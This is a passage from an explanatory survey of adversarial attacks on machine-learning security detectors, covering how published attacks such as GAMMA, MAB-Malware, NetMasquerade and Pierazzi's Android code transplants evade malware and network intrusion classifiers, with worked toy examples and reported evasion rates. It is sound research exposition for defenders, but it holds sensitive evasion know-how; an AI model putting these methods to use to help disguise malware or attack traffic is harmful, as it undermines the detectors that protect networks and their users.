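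Suppose an attacker's surrogate of the toy classifier assigns the four harmless features weights of −0.5, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.7, when the true weights are −0.7, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.8. The cosine between these two sets of weights is 0.98, so an attack computed on the surrogate has nearly the full effect on the real classifier. But the attack can still stop too early. Suppose the original program scores 2.2 on the surrogate and 2.5 on the real classifier. Adding the three features with the most negative surrogate weights lowers the surrogate's score to −0.1, but the real score is still 0.4, so the real classifier flags the program. Adding the fourth feature lowers the real score to −0.3. This is why attacks that push well past the surrogate's boundary tend to transfer better than those that make the smallest sufficient change.

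The third influence on transfer is how much the surrogate would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample. An attack built on an unstable surrogate may exploit a quirk that the target does not share. Demontis and colleagues tested these influences partly on data from DREBIN, a detector of Android malware that records whether an app has particular permissions, web addresses and other components. They added up to 30 features to the feature list of each of 1,000 malicious apps. Attacks generally transferred better from surrogates held to simpler, smoother solutions during training than from more complex models of the same type. Simpler targets were also harder to evade.

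Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, withstood attacks poorly on handwritten digits and much better on Android apps. The digit attack changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to change at least one that each tree tested. The app attack changed only a few features, and many of the trees tested none of them. A model's robustness can therefore depend heavily on which changes the attacker may make.

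The attacker does not need a ready-made training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of images and labelled them using queries, each of which sends the target one input to observe its response. They trained a surrogate on the labelled images, then made a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest. They queried the target for labels for the new images and repeated the process, doubling the training set each time. Random inputs had not worked, apparently because they looked too little like real ones.

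Papernot and colleagues used the method against models that they had trained through services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, without seeing the models' internals. The models misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the altered inputs. Those inputs were images, though, and an altered program has the added constraint that it must still run. The surrogate can also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

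### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also skip the surrogate model and change the input based on the detector's output. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides attackers into those who can compute gradients, those who see only a score, and those who see only a verdict.

The difference is large even in the toy example. An attacker who sees scores can learn the weight of every harmless feature in five queries, one for the original program and one with each of the four features added on its own. An attacker who sees only "flagged" or "passed" gets "flagged" for all 14 combinations of one, two or three harmless features. Adding all four at once would succeed immediately, but a real classifier may have thousands of features, and the attacker may not know which are harmless.

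Genetic algorithms are a common way to search without gradients. They generate many altered versions of a file, keep those with the lowest scores, combine and alter them again, and repeat. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* describes one such attack, by Xu and colleagues, that inserts and deletes parts of PDF files. The paper warns that the method is a poor fit for an attacker with limited time or queries.

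Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, describe a way to reduce the cost for Windows programs. The search inserts blocks taken from harmless programs and decides how to use those blocks, so it does not have to choose every byte separately. They also restate the whole optimisation:

maximise L(h(x; δ), y; θ) subject to c(δ) ≤ ε.

Here x is the program file, h is a kind of edit known to keep the program working, δ holds the settings of that edit, and c measures its size, for example as the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. Because δ now specifies an edit to a file, rather than noise added to a list of numbers as in the earlier formulas, any solution the search finds is already a file. The hard part is now defining h, because someone has to work out which edits are safe for each file format.

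### From feature lists back to real objects

Many attacks assume that an altered feature list can be turned back into a file, an assumption that *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* makes explicit. A recent network experiment shows how easily this assumption can fail. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used PANDA, an attack framework that turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet. Its designers made the conversion reversible so that altered images could be turned back into packets. The attack applied FGSM only to the 32 columns that encode the time between packets.

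In memory, the altered images clearly changed an autoencoder's reconstruction error. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the traffic as packets and read it back, the error returned almost to its original malicious value. Saving undid much of the attack because packet timestamps must be whole microseconds and cannot decrease from one packet to the next. An attack that succeeds in memory therefore needs checking on saved packets. The result does not rule out timing attacks in general, since PANDA had reported successful evasion.

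Most feature mappings cannot be reversed, even in theory. The toy mapping records whether a program has a certain feature and ignores everything else, so many different programs produce the same list, and some lists may match no working program. An attacker also has no slope to follow from the features back to the code, because an instruction is either present or absent. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects.

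In their account, the attacker starts with a real object z and applies a sequence of changes T. The feature mapping φ turns the result into a feature list, and the attacker looks for

the T that minimises f(φ(T(z))),

where f falls below zero once the model assigns the object to the class the attacker wants. The altered object must also satisfy four constraints.

Attackers can use only changes they can make automatically, which Pierazzi and colleagues call available transformations. For the toy program, these are additions only. The modified object must also keep its semantics, so malware must still do its harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice attackers either check that the modified program passes a chosen set of tests or use only changes that cannot affect behaviour.

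Plausibility requires the object to look genuine to a person inspecting it, which is hard to check automatically. Finally, the changes have to survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips unused code before classification. One earlier attack disguised Android malware by adding individual entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, but a defender could find and remove permissions that the app never uses. If preprocessing removed the toy feature with weight −0.4, the score would rise from −0.3 to 0.1 and the classifier would flag the program again.

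### Side effects and the conditions for an attack

Changing a real program seldom affects only the intended feature. Suppose the fourth harmless feature in the toy example is a call to a system function. The call needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares them adds another feature, one associated with malware that has a weight of +0.5. The attacker expected a score of −0.3, but the program scores 0.2 and the classifier flags it.

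Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If x is the original feature list, δ* is the change the attacker wanted and η stands for the side effects, then the finished object has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

Side effects can raise or lower the score because they come from the need to keep the program working, not from following the gradient. The same code can also have different side effects in different programs, since one program may already contain what the code needs while another has to import it. An attacker who aims for a score far below the threshold can tolerate larger unexpected increases.

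Two theorems connect the spaces. The first is that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space. Any sequence of real changes produces some total change in the features, side effects included. If the altered program passes the detector, that total change is a successful feature-space attack. It is also permitted, because the constraints on real objects are at least as strict as those on feature lists.

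Without the fourth harmless feature, for example, the toy attacker cannot get below 0.5, however the program is written. A defender who could prove that no feature-space attack existed would therefore rule out every real attack under the same constraints. A failed gradient search does not prove this, as the neural network results in the PDF experiment showed.

According to the second theorem, a real attack is guaranteed to exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows valid real changes that produce every permitted feature change exactly. The condition on changes roughly holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but it fails for the toy program because no available change adds the fourth feature without the side effect.

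The condition is stricter than necessary, since an attacker needs only one achievable change that evades the detector. The attacker in the toy example could look for a different piece of code with the same harmless feature and a smaller side effect. If the side effect added 0.2 to the score instead of 0.5, the final score would be −0.1 and the program would pass. An attacker who can control only some of the features exactly can also restrict the search to those.

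### Moving harmless code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues used this strategy on real Android apps, choosing pieces of code from harmless apps and adding them to malicious ones. They targeted DREBIN, which uses a linear classifier like the toy one, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN. Sec-SVM spreads its weight more evenly over the features, so each added feature lowers the score less. If no harmless feature in the toy classifier had a weight below −0.4, an attacker starting from 2.5 would need seven additions instead of four.

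The data consisted of 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many anti-virus products. An app counted as harmless if none of them had flagged it and as malicious if at least four had. A random two-thirds of the apps were used for training and the rest for testing. The split ignored dates so that changes in malware over time would not help the attacker. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

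For each of the most useful harmless features, the researchers collected several pieces of code that contained it, along with whatever each piece needed to run. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, and discarded those whose overall contribution looked malicious. The attack then added the most helpful pieces to a malicious app until the app's predicted score was low enough. No piece could add more than one new permission or any permission that Android lists as dangerous.

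The inserted code runs only if a condition is true, and that condition is always false when the app runs, so the code should leave the app's malicious behaviour unchanged. Static analysis cannot easily determine that the condition is always false, which makes it difficult to identify the code as dead and remove it.

The researchers attacked only malicious apps that the classifier already detected. In the low-confidence setting, the score only had to cross the threshold, while in the high-confidence setting it had to fall well within the range of harmless apps. The table shows how often the tools produced an altered app without an error.

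| Classifier | Malicious apps detected before the attack | Altered without error, low confidence | Altered without error, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 5,330 of 5,952 | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 4,108 of 5,952 | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Every app that the tools altered without error evaded the classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues report this as 100% success and attribute the errors to bugs in a program-analysis tool. Counting the apps with errors as failures gives evasion rates of about 73% to 90%, which is a fairer measure of what the prototype achieved. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

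Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but this added little difficulty because one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it. Feature count is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The apps modified to evade Sec-SVM were close in size and similar measures to those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the range of ordinary harmless apps. Sec-SVM also caught only 69% of the unaltered malware, against 90% for DREBIN, though the researchers attribute part of the gap to their own training procedure.

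They installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which would reveal serious damage but not whether every malicious function still worked. The claim that these functions still work rests on the argument that the added code never runs. Code that never runs would also do little to help the malware evade dynamic analysis.

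## Attacks on network intrusion detectors

An attacker can disguise a malicious program by adding code that never runs, but the packets of a network attack must reach another machine and have the intended effect there. The attacker can still choose the packets' timing, number and size, and published attacks on learned network detectors mainly change these properties. Attackers decide what to change by guessing, by practising on similar traffic, or by testing variants against the running detector.

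### What a sender can change

A flow from an attacker's machine might contain 10 packets carrying 1,000 bytes over 2 seconds, answered by 8 packets carrying 4,000 bytes. The attacker can stretch the flow to 4 seconds by pausing between packets. If the receiving program ignores extra bytes, the attacker can also add 20 meaningless bytes to each packet, raising the total sent to 1,200. The attacker can send more packets too. But changing the destination address or port would misdirect the attack, and the attacker doesn't directly control the replies, which come from someone else's machine.

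Many features also depend on one another. Stretching the flow lowers the sending rate from 5 packets a second to 2.5, and padding raises the average packet size from 100 bytes to 120. An attacker cannot give a flow more bytes, a smaller average packet size and the same number of packets all at once. These are side-effect features, as in the Android attack, but many can be calculated from other features with simple arithmetic.

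elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rated how easily a sender can move each feature without breaking the attack. Each feature gets five marks between 0 and 1, and its score is their geometric mean, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Features that identify the protocol or an address get a zero, as do features of the replies that the sender cannot influence. Other drawbacks only lower a mark. For example, a feature that is closely correlated with k others gets a mark of

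0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ.

If the longest gap between packets is correlated with two other features and has no other drawback, this mark is 0.625 and the score is the fifth root of 0.625, or 0.91. The average gap depends on every packet in the flow, which adds a mark of 0.5 and lowers the score to 0.79. elShehaby and Matrawy count a feature as easy to move if it scores at least 0.87.

By this measure, 18 of the 47 features in one public dataset (38%) and 31 of the 88 in another (35%) are easy to change. Another 25 features in the first dataset and 38 in the second score zero. The scores reflect judgement about how networks behave, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect engineers to adjust them. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) gives the sender less freedom. It studies detectors for the Internet of Things, connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors.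 Of the 13 features these detectors use, the sender directly controls only duration, packets sent and bytes sent. Five more depend partly on those three, and the sender cannot change the other five.

Changing a few features may be enough to evade a detector. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an experiment in which changing five randomly selected features succeeded half the time, though they object that it altered feature lists rather than traffic. Such counts are also based on an attacker who controls only one end of the connection. When malware reports to its operator's own server, the operator controls both ends and can pad and delay the replies as well.

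In another respect, the counts overstate what the attacker can do. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, point out that an attacker usually issues commands on a machine, whose software produces the packets. A router copies those packets to the detector, and the attacker has no access to the copy or the features computed from it. Verkerken and colleagues reviewed 316 papers and found that earlier experiments had altered previously collected data. Adding exactly 12 bytes to the third packet of a flow is easy in a recording but may be impractical on a live machine, particularly if the traffic is encrypted.

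### Changing traffic without feedback

The least demanding attack needs no knowledge of the detector and no queries. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested this kind of attack on several years of recorded traffic from an organisation with more than 300 machines. They altered the malicious packets and ran both the altered and original versions through 48 detectors. To study concept drift, the gradual change in normal activity or malware that makes a trained model less accurate, they ran one test over 8 days and another over 4 years. The changes lowered the detection rate, but in some cases they worked against the attacker.

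An attacker who changes traffic without knowing where the classifier's decision boundary lies can cause the classifier to flag traffic that would otherwise have passed. Suppose a classifier flags flows of 300 to 500 bytes because one botnet (a group of infected machines under one operator's control) produced flows of that size. Adding 60 bytes moves a 470-byte flow out of that range but moves a 270-byte flow into it.

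elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the blind padding attack with its published code, which adds a few random bytes to packets. They trained four models on recordings of malware and harmless traffic, and tested packets sent by TCP, which confirms delivery, and by UDP, which does not.

| Model | TCP attacks that evaded it | UDP attacks that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
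| Support vector machine | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 38.4% |

The success rate counts malicious traffic that a model caught before padding but missed afterwards. It leaves out malicious traffic that the model caught only after padding, so the attacker's net gain could be smaller than these figures. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) still ranks simple blind changes as the most practical attacks on network detectors, but notes that their effects are inconsistent. It found that continually retraining a detector may weaken some other attacks. Retraining would probably not affect blind changes, because they do not depend on the model's gradients.

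Verkerken and colleagues tried a blind change that an ordinary attacker could certainly make, altering one character in the command that starts a password-guessing attack on SSH, a remote login service. A detector that had caught every flow from the original command caught none from the altered one. This happened both with standard public datasets and on a real network.

The altered command produced flows with different features, and the detector had been trained only on the original command's flows. As described earlier, a classifier can miss an attack that does not look normal if the training set had no examples like it. The result is weak evidence of how powerful evasion attacks are, because a detector trained on several versions of the command might have caught the new one. Verkerken and colleagues do not claim that every alternative command evades detection.

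### Practising on similar traffic

An attacker can choose changes less blindly by training a surrogate model on traffic like the target's. Debicha (2023), in *Adv-Bot*, set out to create botnet traffic that avoids detection while the botnet still performs all its malicious functions. Debicha and colleagues later developed an attack for the Internet of Things that moves malicious flows towards the average harmless flow. For each feature they choose to alter, the new value at step t is

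x′ = x + ct(m − x),

where x is the original value, m is the average among harmless flows and c is a small constant.

If harmless flows last 5 seconds on average and c is 0.1, the method would lengthen a 1-second malicious flow to 1.4 seconds in the first step and 1.8 in the second. At each step, it tries changing duration, packets sent and bytes sent separately, then in combination. It clips any impossible value to the nearest permitted one, and it stops when the surrogate classifies the flow as harmless or after 10 steps. This is a mimicry attack in feature space. It needs no gradient, so it works as easily on decision trees as on neural networks.

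Debicha and colleagues split each of two public datasets in half, with one half used to train the defender's detectors and the other for the attacker. They tested four types of detector: k-nearest neighbours, which compares a flow with the most similar training examples; a decision tree; a random forest; and XGBoost, which builds trees that correct one another's errors. All four had scored above 90% on precision and recall. The table shows the share of altered attacks that each still detected.

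| Defender's model | Average over four types of surrogate | Against its most effective surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 50% |
| Random forest | 53% | 49% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 53% |

A random forest was the most effective surrogate in every case, even when the target was a different type of model, so an attacker did not need to know the target's type. Results varied more with the type of attack. Detection of traffic from backdoors, which give an intruder continuing access, fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four models. XGBoost's detection of floods from many machines fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset but only from 96% to 38% on the other. Many flows evaded detection after a single step, and the average change in duration was never much more than a second.

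The attacker had an unusual advantage because both halves of the data came from the same recordings. Debicha and colleagues describe an outsider who builds a similar network and records its traffic, but that data would probably match the target's less closely. The attack also altered only feature values and sent no packets. Clipping keeps the values plausible, but traffic with those values might not still work as an attack. A backdoor could easily still work if its traffic took an extra second, but a flood of 1,000 packets that takes 2 seconds instead of 1 hits its target at half the rate.

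In a test using another team's attack code, elShehaby and Matrawy altered 4,533 feature lists under rules meant to keep related features consistent. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, succeeded on 59.7% of them, while an attack that estimated gradients from queries succeeded on 19.8%. These attacks also changed only the feature lists, not actual network traffic.

### Looking for indirect signs

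Outsiders can seldom observe a network detector's output directly, because its alerts go to the operators, who may not react for hours. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, regard repeated queries as resource-intensive and easy to notice, so their attacker relies on indirect observations and interacts with the target as little as possible. Such an attack uses a side channel, which is information leaked by something other than the detector's verdict, such as a change in how the network responds.

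The method uses these observations to estimate which features the detector is sensitive to. It uses change-point detection to find when a series of measurements shifts to a new level, then causality analysis to try to separate features that influence the response from those that merely change at the same time. If responses slow from about 20 milliseconds to 80 shortly after the attacker starts sending larger packets, packet size becomes a candidate, and the attacker would then concentrate on changing it.

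Ennaji and colleagues report that the attack evades detection with little interaction. But responses also slow down because of congestion, a busy server or a change of route. An attacker who examines 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of a coincidental shift, has a 64% chance of at least one false lead. Repeating the measurements would remove most false leads, but the attack would then lose the advantage of needing little interaction. If a detector only receives a copy of the traffic, its verdict has no effect on the network until an operator or another system acts on the alert.

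### Learning from blocked traffic

A system that blocks traffic gives the attacker a much clearer signal. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors that sit in the traffic's path and drop flows they classify as malicious. The attack, NetMasquerade, needs no access to the model, its features or its training data. The attacker sends harmless probes with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack. If a machine behind the detector replies, the attacker knows the probe passed.

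NetMasquerade first trains a model on public recordings of ordinary internet traffic. The model learns to fill in hidden values in sequences of packet sizes and delays, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. A second model then selects values in a malicious flow to hide, and the first model replaces them with values typical of ordinary traffic. For example, it might replace one of many identical short delays with a longer delay that often follows packets of that size.

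The second model uses reinforcement learning, trying changes to a flow and adjusting its choices according to a reward. It earns the reward when the altered flow passes the detector, but loses some of it if the flow has changed more than necessary or if the change would weaken the attack. NetMasquerade imitates the packet sizes and delays of normal traffic, much as polymorphic blending copied its byte frequencies. The detectors that NetMasquerade targets do not read packet contents, so encryption does not affect the attack.

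Liu and colleagues tested it against six detection systems in 80 scenarios, covering floods and stealthier attacks, and report a success rate above 96.65%. No scenario needed more than 10 changes to a flow. Some of the detectors had defences against earlier attacks. One had certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the verdict, but the proof does not cover changes outside that set.

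The altered traffic used nearly the same bandwidth as the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.013. This is fairly good evidence that a flood would still do harm, since floods work through volume. It is weaker evidence that an attack would still work if it depends on a precise exchange of messages.

The attack depends on how the detector responds to malicious flows, as well as on its model. Liu and colleagues assume that the detector drops or slows a malicious flow but does not ban the address that sent it. They argue that many systems avoid such bans because many legitimate users can share one address. If a system did ban the sender after a few blocked probes, the attacker would need new addresses to keep learning. A reply can also be missing because a packet got lost or the destination did not answer, so the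 attacker will sometimes wrongly conclude that the detector blocked a probe.

### Lowering an autoencoder's error

Anomaly detectors built on autoencoders learn only from normal traffic, so moving an attack into a region without training examples, as the altered SSH command did, is likely to raise an alarm. The attacker instead has to lower the reconstruction error.

Kitsune is a widely studied detector of this kind. It divides its features into groups, and a separate small autoencoder reconstructs each group. Another autoencoder receives the reconstruction errors from all the groups and learns which combinations are normal. Its own reconstruction error is the final score, so Kitsune can detect an unusual pattern of small errors as well as a single large one.

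In a toy version, three small autoencoders handle timing, packet size and packet count. On normal traffic, each has an error of about 0.1. A scan for open ports on a network produces errors of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. If the last autoencoder rebuilds these as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its root-mean-square error is

√((0.5² + 0² + 0.4²)/3) ≈ 0.37,

which is above a threshold of 0.2. Slowing the scan and sending fewer packets might reduce the first and third errors to 0.3. The score would then fall to 0.16, and the scan would pass. But if the attacker also padded the packets and raised the size error to 0.4, the score would climb back to 0.24 and trigger an alarm.

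Ennaji and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used FGSM, the one-step gradient method, to lower the error of Kitsune's autoencoders. They object that it changed every feature according to the gradient's direction and ignored the relationships between features. The attack therefore showed that the model was vulnerable, but not that any traffic could exploit the weakness.

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered recorded packets instead. With very limited knowledge of the detector, they changed the packets' timing, added padding and inserted redundant connection requests. Their evasion rate against Kitsune exceeded 97% in half of the cases they tested. This is much better evidence than altered feature lists, because Kitsune had to compute its features from the modified packets.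 Verkerken and colleagues' objection still applies, because the traffic is an edited recording.

In *PANDA*, Swain, Kumar and colleagues tried to apply gradient methods from image recognition to network traffic, using the packet images described earlier. Each row of an image holds 235 bits that encode one packet's addresses, ports, length and time since the previous packet. Their surrogate is an autoencoder trained on images of normal traffic. According to Bunzel and Siwakoti, the attacker knows the target's model type and input features, and can collect harmless traffic from similar devices.

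To lower the reconstruction error L, the attack changes only the timing bits:

x′ = Π(x − ε · sign(∇ₓL) · M),

where M is 1 for timing bits and 0 for all others, and Π keeps every value between 0 and 1. (Bunzel and Siwakoti print a plus sign before ε, which would raise the error.) Addresses, ports and lengths stay the same, so the packets still reach the right destination. Timing changes suit the attacks they tested, which included scanning for open ports and for running services, since a scan can usually wait.

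Bunzel and Siwakoti report that PANDA's altered traffic reliably evaded the surrogate and also transferred to other detectors. In their own test, saving the traffic as packets undid most of the effect. The size of the change probably contributed to this, along with the timestamp limits described earlier. They set ε to 0.5, which changes every altered bit from 0 or 1 to exactly 0.5, a value that a bit in a real packet cannot have.

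The alarm threshold also affects how hard it is to evade detection. PANDA's surrogate raises an alarm when the error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on normal training traffic, so about 5% of that traffic would trigger an alarm. Few operators would keep the threshold that low, and a higher one makes evasion easier.

### Results compared

The evasion rates come from different detectors, datasets and kinds of malicious traffic, so they cannot be meaningfully ranked. The table lists them with the evidence that the altered attack could exist on a network and still work.

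| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Were real packets altered? | Evidence that the attack still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind padding, repeated by elShehaby and Matrawy | Nothing about the detector | 0% to 39.4% evaded detection | Yes, in recordings | Packets stayed within length limits and had correct checksums |
| Altered command, Verkerken and colleagues | Another way to run the attack | Detection fell from 100% to 0% | The attacking machine sent new packets | The command ran on a real network |
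| Shift towards harmless flows, Debicha and colleagues | Traffic very similar to the target's | Detection fell from over 90% to averages of 49% to 64% | No, only feature values | Values stayed within permitted ranges |
| NetMasquerade, Liu and colleagues | Block-or-pass responses | Over 96.65% evaded detection | Yes | Training penalised weaker attacks, and bandwidth barely changed |
| Altered recordings against Kitsune, Han and colleagues | Very limited knowledge | Over 97% evaded detection in half of cases | Yes, in recordings | The method allowed only changes meant to preserve the attack |
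| PANDA, repeated by Bunzel and Siwakoti | Model type, features and similar normal traffic | The error changed in memory but nearly recovered in saved packets | Yes, but the effect mostly disappeared | Only timing changed |

Attackers with more knowledge did not reliably do better. The altered command required no model or training data, yet it completely defeated its target detector, while an attack using a surrogate model trained on half of the same dataset left about half of the attacks detectable. The surrogate attack made small adjustments to three features of an existing flow. A different command can change the whole flow at once, including the replies, because the target machine responds to the command it receives.

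## Attacks on malware classifiers

A malware classifier receives the attacker's file byte for byte, whereas a network detector never receives exactly what the attacker typed. Without alerting the defender, the attacker can produce any number of versions of the file, run them to check that they still work, and score them with a local copy of the model if one is available. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, consider it plausible that an attacker could extract such a copy, because vendors install models on customers' computers.

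Program files also leave a lot of room for changes. A Windows program consists of headers that describe it, followed by sections that hold its code and data, and Windows ignores much of the file. Every program still starts with a header for the older DOS system, but a modern program needs only two of the values in it, as Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) explain in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. Compilers leave unused gaps inside sections, and extra bytes after the last section don't affect the running program.

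Researchers have studied attacks that add content the malware never uses, alter descriptive fields such as section names and checksums, or replace code with different instructions that do the same thing. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *MAB-Malware* that changing a single byte in the wrong place can stop malware from loading or doing harm.

### What the static models read

Most published attacks on Windows malware classifiers have targeted the same two models, both trained on EMBER. The security company Endgame released EMBER, a public dataset of features from about 1.1 million files, in 2018.

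The EMBER model is a collection of decision trees that correct one another's errors. The version that Demetrio and colleagues attacked takes 2,381 numbers per file as input. These numbers describe the file's headers, sections, text strings and the functions it imports from Windows libraries. They also record how often each of the 256 byte values occurs and how random the bytes look in different parts of the file.

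The other target, MalConv, is a neural network that takes in a file's raw bytes instead of hand-made features. It converts each byte into eight numbers learned in training and looks for patterns across the file. The original design reads only the first 2 megabytes of a file, and the released version reads only the first megabyte. If a file is already longer than the limit, anything added to its end never reaches the model.

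Both models process the whole of a short file, including the parts that never run, so unused content can change the verdict. Suppose a malicious program of 200 kilobytes is 10% readable text, and harmless programs average 40%. If the attacker adds 300 kilobytes that are 60% text, the new file contains 20 + 180 = 200 kilobytes of text out of 500, or 40%. Polymorphic blending changed the byte frequencies of network packets in the same way, but the program receiving the packets had to cope with the padding, whereas nothing uses the material added to the file.

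An attacker who has MalConv's parameters can compute a gradient only for the eight numbers that represent each byte, and must then choose a real byte value that comes close. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks with full knowledge have been nearly perfect, though a real attacker would rarely have that knowledge. Decision trees have no gradient. The better-known attacks therefore search by querying the classifier.

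### Adding harmless content

GAMMA, the attack that Demetrio and colleagues developed, takes blocks of data from harmless programs and searches for the best combination to add to a malicious one. It solves

minimise f(x ⊕ s) + λC(s) subject to q ≤ T,

where x is the malicious program, s lists the fraction of each block to add, ⊕ means adding them, and f is the detector's score. C is the total size of the additions, λ sets how much size matters, and q is the number of queries, which may not exceed T. If λ is 0.001 per kilobyte, a block of 100 kilobytes costs 0.1. It is worth adding if it lowers the score by 0.15 but not if it lowers it by 0.05.

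GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm that tries ten combinations of blocks at a time, drawn from a set of 75. When the detector returns only a verdict, GAMMA discards every version that the detector flags. Once it has a version that passes, it uses the remaining queries to make the additions smaller.

Demetrio and colleagues tested GAMMA on 500 malicious programs. The table shows the share that each model still detected and the average amount of data added. The rows with scores are for the lightest penalty on size.

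| Where the content went | Feedback and queries | EMBER model | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the file | Score, 500 | 28% (941 KB) | 6% (927 KB) |
| End of the file | Verdict only, 30 | 35% (945 KB) | 6% (835 KB) |
| New sections | Score, 500 | 14% (1,227 KB) | 4% (935 KB) |
| New sections | Verdict only, 30 | 31% (1,080 KB) | 4% (880 KB) |

Against MalConv, the attack worked nearly as well with 30 yes-or-no answers from the classifier as with 500 scores. Against the EMBER model, adding new sections to the file worked better than padding it, probably because new sections also change the features that describe the file's structure. Adding random bytes had almost no effect, so it mattered that the added content came from harmless files. Limiting the size of the additions made the attack less effective, since the heaviest size penalty cut them to between about 300 and 360 kilobytes but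 left detection at 39% to 63%.

These are detection rates, not evasion rates, and the models missed some malware even before it was altered. On a larger collection of unaltered malware, the EMBER model detected 95% and MalConv only 69%. At those thresholds, the models also flagged about 4% of harmless programs, far more than an operator would accept. A stricter limit on false alarms would make evasion easier.

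Demetrio and colleagues also packed programs with UPX, a common tool that compresses a program so that it unpacks itself when run. Packing barely changed either model's scores for malware, although an attacker might expect it to hide everything from static analysis. It also raised both models' scores for harmless programs. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that the models treat packing itself as a sign of malice, because the training data contained many packed malicious programs and few packed harmless ones.

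### Learning which changes work

GAMMA starts a new search for each program. MAB-Malware, the attack that Song and colleagues built, carries what it learns from one program to the next. It treats each pairing of a change with its content, such as a new section filled with a particular block of harmless data, as a slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out. (The problem of choosing between such machines is known as the multi-armed bandit, which gives the attack its initials.)

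For each pairing, the attack keeps a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. The curve starts flat and shifts with each success or failure. To choose the next change, the attack draws a random value from every curve and picks the pairing with the highest. A pairing with three successes and one failure has an estimated success rate of 4/6, or about 67%. The value drawn for an untried pairing has a one-in-three chance of beating the value drawn for that one, so the attack keeps exploring while mostly using what has worked.

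When a version of the malware evades the detector, MAB-Malware undoes the changes one at a time and keeps only those needed for evasion. It credits the success only to those changes. Usually one or two were enough.

Song and colleagues tested MAB-Malware on 5,000 programs, each flagged by at least 80% of the anti-virus engines on VirusTotal. The attack received only the classifiers' verdicts. Its evasion rate was 97.7% against MalConv and 74.4% against the EMBER model, compared with 63.6% and 50.0% for the verdict-only version of GAMMA. GAMMA's result against MalConv is much worse than its designers' own figures would lead one to expect, which is another reason not to rank attacks by rates from different experiments.

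Gym-malware, an earlier attack based on reinforcement learning, did no better in this comparison with its learned strategy than with random choices. Song and colleagues attribute this to a search space too large to explore in 60 trials and a reward that credited useless changes along with useful ones. A random search using MAB-Malware's set of changes also did much worse than MAB-Malware, so part of the advantage comes from how MAB-Malware chooses changes.

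Both attacks rely mainly on content and fields that the program does not need. A defender could strip some of these before classification, as in the Android example with unused permissions. Malware Makeover, an attack by Lucas and colleagues, is harder to counter this way because it changes the code itself. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), it either rewrites instructions in place or moves them elsewhere in the file, and neither change should affect what the program computes. It uses hill climbing, which makes a change, keeps it if it helps and otherwise tries another. The version for attackers who cannot see the model's internals differs from the white-box version only in how it picks the next change.

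These attacks date from about 2020, and the models they targeted were trained on files collected in 2017 and 2018. They showed that static models of that generation were easy to evade, but they provide little evidence about current ones.

### Models trained on newer files

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the dataset with 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. It covers three kinds of Windows program as well as Android apps, Linux programs and PDF files. The feature list grew to 2,568 numbers and now includes details of digital certificates. It also includes 88 kinds of error or warning that occur when software reads a badly formed file, and these might expose clumsy alterations.

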